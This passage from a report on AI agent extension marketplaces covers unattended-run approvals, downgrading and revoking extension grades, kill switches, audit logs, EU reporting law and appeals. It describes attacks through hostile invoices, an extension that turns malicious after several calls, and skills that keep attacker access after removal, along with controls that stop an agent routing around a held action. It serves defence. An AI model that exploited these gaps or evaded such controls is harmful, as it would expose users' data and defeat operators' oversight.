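A short trial can also give the wrong verdict on a particular skill. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes an exam for robot skills that allowed no safety aborts in 100 attempts. A skill with a true abort rate of 1% would pass 37% of the time, and one with a 3% rate would pass 5% of the time. The researchers retested four borderline skills on 300 new layouts and concluded that one had probably failed through bad luck.

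Independence is hard to achieve. The team can learn little about a sixth supplier from 300 invoices sent by the same five. Three hundred runs would also take about ten months at one run a night, and Northgate would probably release a new version before then. Most of the evidence will therefore have to come from tests on copies of real data.

Well-chosen tests can provide evidence much faster than ordinary runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 520 clean trials are only about 1.3 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%, so they barely distinguish the two rates. If an unsafe system fails a particular test 90% of the time and an acceptable one fails it 10% of the time, passing that test once distinguishes the two systems as strongly as about 4,400 clean ordinary trials distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%. The 90% and 10% are illustrative,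 but the comparison is a good reason to plant hostile invoices rather than wait for a real one.

The calculation fails for an extension that waits before misbehaving, such as the server that turned hostile after three calls, because its failure rate isn't constant. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that a stricter test before certification can't solve this if nobody checks later behaviour or can withdraw the certificate. A limit on losses still works on the 301st run, which is why the checklist puts the worst loss before reliability.

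### What current products allow

The unattended modes at Anthropic and OpenAI have useful limits, but none of the limits below depends on an extension's grade.

Claude Tag, a public beta, lets people give Claude tasks in a Slack channel. When a member asks for something, Claude can use that member's connectors with permission. According to Anthropic, work that Claude starts by itself never uses them and relies on the channel's access instead. A routine in the finance channel therefore can't use the clerk's personal mail connector. It can still reach everything the channel's shared accounts can reach, so an administrator needs to limit what those accounts can access.

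Scheduled tasks in Claude Code have a riskier default. They include all of the user's connectors unless the user removes them. Claude can write through these connectors as well as read, and its actions appear under the user's name. A "successful" status means only that the run ended without a reported error, so the user must open the transcript to check whether Claude did the work. An older version of the documentation described runs with no approval prompts, but some runs now stop and wait for the user.

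ChatGPT's workspace agents can also run on a schedule. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, changes made through apps need approval by default, but an agent's builder can set some apps to "Never ask". The builder can also add constraints, such as letting an agent send email only to one domain. Such a constraint limits what the agent can request but doesn't filter what the app returns.

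OpenAI applies a company's general app permissions to ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but workspace agents follow the approval settings their builders chose. An administrator who has set every app to "Always ask" should therefore still check each scheduled agent separately.

In Slack, a run can't pause while each person signs in, so OpenAI generally has agents there use shared connections. Anyone who can use the agent may then be working through an account with more access than their own. A service account with access only to the task's files is much safer than the builder's personal account.

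### When an unattended run needs an approval

OpenAI advises teams that use an agent to prepare sales meetings to do a test run before relying on scheduled delivery. The test should show what happens when the agent tries to create a file or send an email. Otherwise, the team may discover only on the morning of the meeting that the agent has been waiting overnight for someone to approve an action.

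The host should turn the blocked action into a draft:

1. It saves the exact call, including the recipients, content and attachments, and doesn't run it.
2. It lets the agent continue only with steps that don't depend on the action, and blocks attempts to get the same effect through another tool.
3. It notifies a named person and gives the draft an expiry time.
4. If the person approves, it checks that the extension, its grade and the relevant data haven't changed, and then runs exactly the saved call.
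5. If nobody answers in time, it cancels the draft.

The check in the fourth step matters because hours may pass between the draft and the approval. If the agent drafts a payment reminder at 2 a.m. and the customer pays at 7 a.m., the host should cancel the reminder even if the clerk approves it at 9 a.m.

If an action needs approval and nobody is there to give it, instructions written in advance must not count as that approval. Anthropic applies this rule to Claude Code's scheduled tasks, where the saved prompt sets the task but can't serve as consent to an action during the run. An automatic reviewer's verdict can't replace the approval either.

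If an agent needs approval partway through work that can't be left half finished, for example after moving the invoices but before updating the payment list, the host should restore the copy it made before the run and report where the agent stopped. If the same task produces many drafts every night, the operator should approve that type of action in advance, where the rules allow it, or move the task to working hours.

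## Downgrading, revoking and appealing a grade

Suppose the store verifies Invoice Sorter 1.5.0, and six days after the release a customer reports that the extension sends attachments to an address Northgate never declared. The cause could be a bug, a stolen account or fraud by Northgate. The store has to protect users before it knows the cause, and be able to reverse its decision if the report is wrong.

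### From the first report to a public account

1. Confirm the finding. A reviewer reproduces the behaviour with the exact version and saves the files, hashes and logs before anyone deletes them.
2. Lower the grade. The store changes the record for that hash and alerts every host that uses its grades.
3. Stop running sessions. Each host ends any session that has loaded the extension, including unattended runs.
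4. Disable installed copies. The host refuses to load files with that hash and reports back to the store.
5. Withdraw credentials. The operator cancels the extension's access at the mail service and replaces every password or key it could read.
6. Tell affected users which version was bad, on which dates, what data it could reach and what they should do now.
7. Publish what happened, including how the version passed its review.

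Confirmation can take days, so the store should pause new installations as soon as it has a credible report. It can lift the pause in minutes if the report is wrong.

The third step is easy to miss. In Metere's design, the host loads skills when it starts and then freezes them for the session so the agent can't alter them. A lower grade therefore has no effect until the next session, unless the host ends the current one.

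Going back to the last good version can also be difficult. Metere's host rejects an older signed manifest once it has seen a newer one, so that attackers can't bring back a version with a known flaw. The old files would need a new signature under a higher version number, and the store should have a procedure for this in advance.

### Why removing a listing isn't enough

Anthropic tells developers that people who installed a delisted plugin stop getting updates and that their copy "may be removed". Any copy that remains won't get fixes through the directory. Claude Code can still run most installed plugins after they are delisted because it copies them to a folder on the user's computer. Anthropic also says Claude Code can usually install a plugin pinned to a commit after the publisher has deleted the branch, as long as the commit is still in the repository.

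Access to an online account is also separate. When the clerk connects a mailbox, the mail service issues a login token and accepts it until it expires or someone cancels it there. Anthropic deletes its copy of the token when a user disconnects a remote connector, and says users can also revoke access at the other service. They should do both after an attack, because deleting Anthropic's copy doesn't disable a stolen one.

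| Action | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the listing | New installations from the store | Installed copies, and installations straight from the repository |
| Disabling the extension in the host | New sessions with the extension | Sessions that have already loaded it, and programs it installed separately |
| Deleting the host's login token | The host's access to the account | Use of a stolen copy of the token |
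| Revoking access at the online service | Further use of that grant | Use of other stolen passwords, and of data already copied |

Malware can outlast the skill that installed it. Some early ClawHub skills set up a scheduled job on the user's computer, and Unit 42 found that this kept the attackers' connection open after the user removed the skill. A host can also reinstall a removed extension by itself. OpenClaw's uninstaller leaves a "disabled" marker for each plugin because the program's startup repair might otherwise restore it.

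### How many copies remain

A simple formula gives the number of copies still in use after a removal:

Remaining copies = installs per day × days before detection × (1 − share removed)

If 200 people a day install Invoice Sorter 1.5.0 and the store stops new installs after six days, 1,200 copies will have been installed. A removal that reaches 90% of them leaves 120.

| Scenario | Copies at detection | Copies left |
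|---|---|---|
| Six days, listing removed but no copies disabled | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Six days, 90% removed | 1,200 | 120 |
| Six days, 95% removed | 1,200 | 60 |
| Three days, 90% removed | 600 | 60 |

The last two rows show the same number of remaining copies, but faster detection also prevents 600 people from installing the extension. If the extension steals passwords the first time it runs, removal comes too late for everyone who has used it. The warning therefore has to go to all 1,200 users, including those whose copies the host has already disabled.

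Even a few leftover copies of an extension that leaks data continuously can do a lot of harm. If installations are steady, the average copy has run for three days when the store detects the problem, for a total of 3,600 days of leaking. The remaining 120 copies add 120 days of leaking every day, so they match that total in 30 days.

The formula covers only new installations. If Invoice Sorter already had 5,000 users and all of them received 1.5.0 automatically, the number of copies would be 6,200. Anthropic shows a plugin's publisher how many accounts have installed it and what share of them use each version, which is close to the data required for this calculation. But Anthropic updates the figures only once a day, and a store can't rely on a malicious publisher to report them, so the store should count the copies itself.

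### Matching the response to the trigger

| Trigger | Immediate response | Grade in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| A new version fails its scan | Hold that version and check whether the current one has the same problem | New version unverified; current version unchanged unless it is affected |
| A version already in use fails a new scan | Pause new installations and have a person examine the finding | Restricted |
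| The review expires | Notify the publisher and operators, ideally a month ahead | Unverified |
| The extension gets a new owner | Stop automatic updates and repeat the identity checks and review | Unverified |
| Attackers exploit a flaw | Switch off the affected tool and give the fix a fast review | Restricted, or blocked if the host can't isolate the flaw |
| A reviewer confirms malice | Carry out all seven steps and hold the publisher's other extensions | Blocked |

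An expired review or a sale doesn't imply fault, so the label should give the reason for the downgrade. Publishers can avoid a gap in the grade by announcing a sale early enough for the store to check the new owner before the transfer.

If an attacker used a stolen account, the store should lock the account and help its owner recover it. A permanent ban would punish the victim and leave the extension's users without a maintainer.

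"Restricted" is the right temporary grade when the host can remove the suspect power, the extension is still useful without it, and nobody has evidence of malice. Suppose attackers have found a way to make Supplier Mail attach the wrong files. The host can block attachments and let the team keep sending plain messages until Northgate fixes the flaw. If the program itself might be malicious, the host should block the whole extension. The restriction needs a named investigator and an end date, or it will become permanent because nobody reviews it.

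### What Anthropic, OpenAI and ClawHub do

While an update is on hold, Anthropic keeps a plugin's last published version available and OpenAI keeps a tool's earlier approved description. ClawHub can hide a listing altogether. The three also handle appeals differently:

| | Anthropic, plugins | OpenAI, remote MCP servers | ClawHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to appeal | Once per decision | One appeal for all the tool changes held in a scan | An appeal form for banned accounts; owners can also request a rescan |
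| Fixing the problem during an appeal | A new commit ends an appeal over a refused version | The publisher must withdraw the appeal first | Owners can upload a fixed version of a blocked listing |

Keeping the last published version available works well when the latest version introduced the fault. It is risky when the scanner has just been updated to detect an older fault, because the published version may contain the same code. A store should run the new check on both versions before leaving either available.

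OpenAI pauses automatic updates to a remote server's tools while an appeal is open. If Northgate appeals a mistaken finding about one tool, a harmless change to another tool may also have to wait. If OpenAI rejects a whole plugin, the developer can appeal by replying to the rejection email.

ClawHub's measures are the broadest. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes holds that can cover a publisher as well as a listing, so that new uploads stay hidden until someone reviews the case. According to OpenClaw's instructions for moderators, a ban revokes the account's access tokens and hides its skills. These measures suit a store where a handful of accounts uploaded hundreds of malicious skills, but they also make a mistaken ban more harmful.

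Revoking a grade quickly still depends on someone acting on warnings. ClawHub, for example, was slow to respond when JFrog reported a malicious skill. A store should give outside researchers an address for reports and a deadline by which a person will answer.

### Records that show what happened

Bouzoukas argues that a marketplace is ready to distribute extensions at scale only if it can answer four questions from its own records. The answers below are for the imaginary incident.

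| Question | Record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What ran? | The version's hash, the user, the session and the time of each call | Invoice Sorter 1.5.0, in 14 sessions since Monday |
| What access did it have? | The permissions in force at the time of each call | Read the "Invoices" folder and save to one directory |
| What did it change or send? | The target and result of each call, and all outgoing connections | 212 files saved; nine connections to an undeclared address |
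| When did it stop? | The time of the order, and the time each host confirmed that the last process had ended | Ordered at 10:05, confirmed on six machines by 10:12; two laptops offline |

A store could answer all four questions alone only by collecting a detailed log of every user's private work, and that log would itself be a target for theft. It makes more sense for the host to keep the activity log where the operator controls it, and for the store to keep the history of versions, grades and shutdown orders. The operator can then share the relevant log entries when there is a complaint.

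The extension must not be able to alter the log, since malware could otherwise erase its own traces. Metere's host gives each irreversible request an ID and records the same ID with the decision and the outcome, so an investigator can follow an email from the agent's request to its delivery. The entries form a hash chain, so changing an old entry breaks its link to the entries after it. However, no log on the host can show what a remote server did with the data it received.

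Bouzoukas also proposes six duties for marketplaces:

- verify publishers' signatures and track versions
- disclose in plain language what each extension can access
- limit risky actions by default
- give users a readable activity history
- maintain a kill switch that actually stops the extension
- remove abusive extensions within a stated time and notify affected users

Stores would publish two figures, backed by records that an independent reviewer can sample. "Coverage" is the percentage of extensions with verified publishers and clear access disclosures, and "response" is the typical time it takes to disable and remove a malicious one. Stores should also publish the share of a malicious extension's copies still active after a day and after a week, because a store could disable most copies within an hour and never reach the rest.

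### What EU law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security rules for software and connected devices on the EU market. Most of these rules apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report serious security problems since 11 September 2026.

The duty covers actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Severe incidents include anything that could put malicious code into the product or its users' systems. If an attacker hijacked Northgate's account and released a version with a backdoor, that would probably count as a severe incident.

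| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page explains that manufacturers report once, through a single platform that passes the information to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, what to do about it. If they don't tell users in time, the national team may do it instead.

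The law firm Addleshaw Goddard warns that a customer complaint or a media report can start the reporting period, and that the duty to report continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product. The duty also covers products on the market before December 2027, according to Jones Day (2026). Northgate therefore needs someone to read its security mailbox at weekends.

The EU's Cyber Resilience regulation puts the duty to report on manufacturers, although NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* states that "all entities" must now report. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The duty also covers publishers outside the EU if they supply the EU market.

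Many AI extensions probably fall outside the EU Cyber Resilience Act. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the Commission's July 2026 guidance, which isn't legally binding but is the best available indication of how authorities will interpret the Act.

| Extension | Does the reporting duty probably apply? |
|---|---|
| Paid extension that customers install | Yes |
| Open-source extension offered free with no commercial purpose | No |
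| Free open-source extension that its publisher uses to make money from another product | Yes |
| Remote MCP server offered only as a service | Usually not |
| Publisher's own server that its installed extension needs in order to work | Yes, as part of the installed product |
| Skill that contains only written instructions | Unclear, because the CRA defines software as computer code |

The duty is also of little use against a dishonest publisher, because the developer of postmark-mcp would have had to report their own backdoor. Stores will gain duties in December 2027 if they count as distributors, meaning businesses that supply a product without changing it. A distributor that learns of a vulnerability must inform the manufacturer, and if the risk is significant it must also alert the authorities immediately. Until then, a store should commit to the same steps voluntarily.

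Open-source foundations that support software intended for commercial use may count as "stewards". Stewards have lighter duties, which apply from 11 December 2027 according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA*, and authorities can't fine them under the CRA. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they still have to report. Reporting doesn't in itself increase anyone's liability, so a publisher has little to gain by waiting for certainty. Orrick notes that the reporting duty overlaps with the rules for reporting personal data breaches, so one incident may require reports under both laws.

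### Who pays for the damage

Store terms generally leave liability with the publisher. Under Anthropic's directory terms, publishers must cover claims against Anthropic that arise from their software. Anthropic can remove an extension at any time and for any reason without liability to its publisher, and has no obligation to monitor what it lists. Under Cursor's terms, Cursor does not certify a plugin's security or accept liability for it by approving it.

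Users may get very little compensation from the store. MCP Market, a directory of MCP servers, limits its total liability to the greater of 100 Canadian dollars or what the user paid it in the previous 12 months. Local law may override such limits, but few people will go to court to challenge them.

That leaves a victim with a claim against the publisher, which is worth nothing if the publisher is anonymous or has no money. A company that depends on an extension should therefore sign its own contract with the publisher, covering notice of incidents, access to records and compensation.

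### Fast removal and honest publishers

At ClawHub's rate of malicious skills, only about 5% of the flags from the scanner in the earlier example would be correct. Suppose a store acts on 100 such flags, and each extension gets 200 installations a day. Pausing all 100 extensions for a day would prevent 1,000 installations of the five malicious ones and delay 19,000 installations of the other 95. The pause is probably worth the delay if the malicious extensions steal passwords. Banning all 100 publishers would shut out 95 honest ones and add little protection during that day.

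Measures that are harder to reverse should require stronger evidence. A single credible warning can justify a pause. Disabling installed copies can halt a customer's work, so a person should confirm the finding first, unless the files match known malware. A ban should require proof that the publisher acted deliberately or repeatedly ignored serious problems. A large number of complaints is not proof on its own, because a competitor can organise them.

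Good figures on how often stores remove legitimate extensions by mistake are hard to find. That makes the appeal process more important, since it is often the only way to discover a mistake.

### What a fair appeal needs

Publishers can't contest a decision without knowing the reason for it. Cursor gives no reasons for rejecting a plugin, but ClawHub lets owners download the scan results for a blocked version. A store can describe the behaviour it found and identify the file involved, while keeping the scanner's exact rule secret so attackers don't learn how to evade it.

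Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear the appeal, and the store should set a deadline for deciding it. Two working days for a pause and ten for a ban seem reasonable, though a small store may need longer. The pause or ban stays in force during the appeal, because otherwise a malicious publisher could appeal just to gain time.

Publishers should also be able to fix a problem without giving up their appeal. Under Anthropic's rules, a developer who thinks a finding is wrong must choose between defending the refused version and releasing a new one. The store could review the new version normally and still decide whether the old finding was correct, since that finding affects the publisher's record. A limit of one appeal per decision is enough to prevent endless disputes, provided the store reopens a case when new evidence appears.

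A publisher who wins an appeal should get back the listing and the grade, and the store should send a correction to everyone who received the warning. When OpenClaw lifts a ban, it restores the skills that the ban had hidden but leaves the old access tokens revoked. This is sensible because the tokens may have leaked and the publisher can easily create new ones.

Stores should publish how many appeals they receive and how many succeed. Those figures exclude publishers who gave up without appealing, so a second reviewer should also recheck a random sample of uncontested removals.
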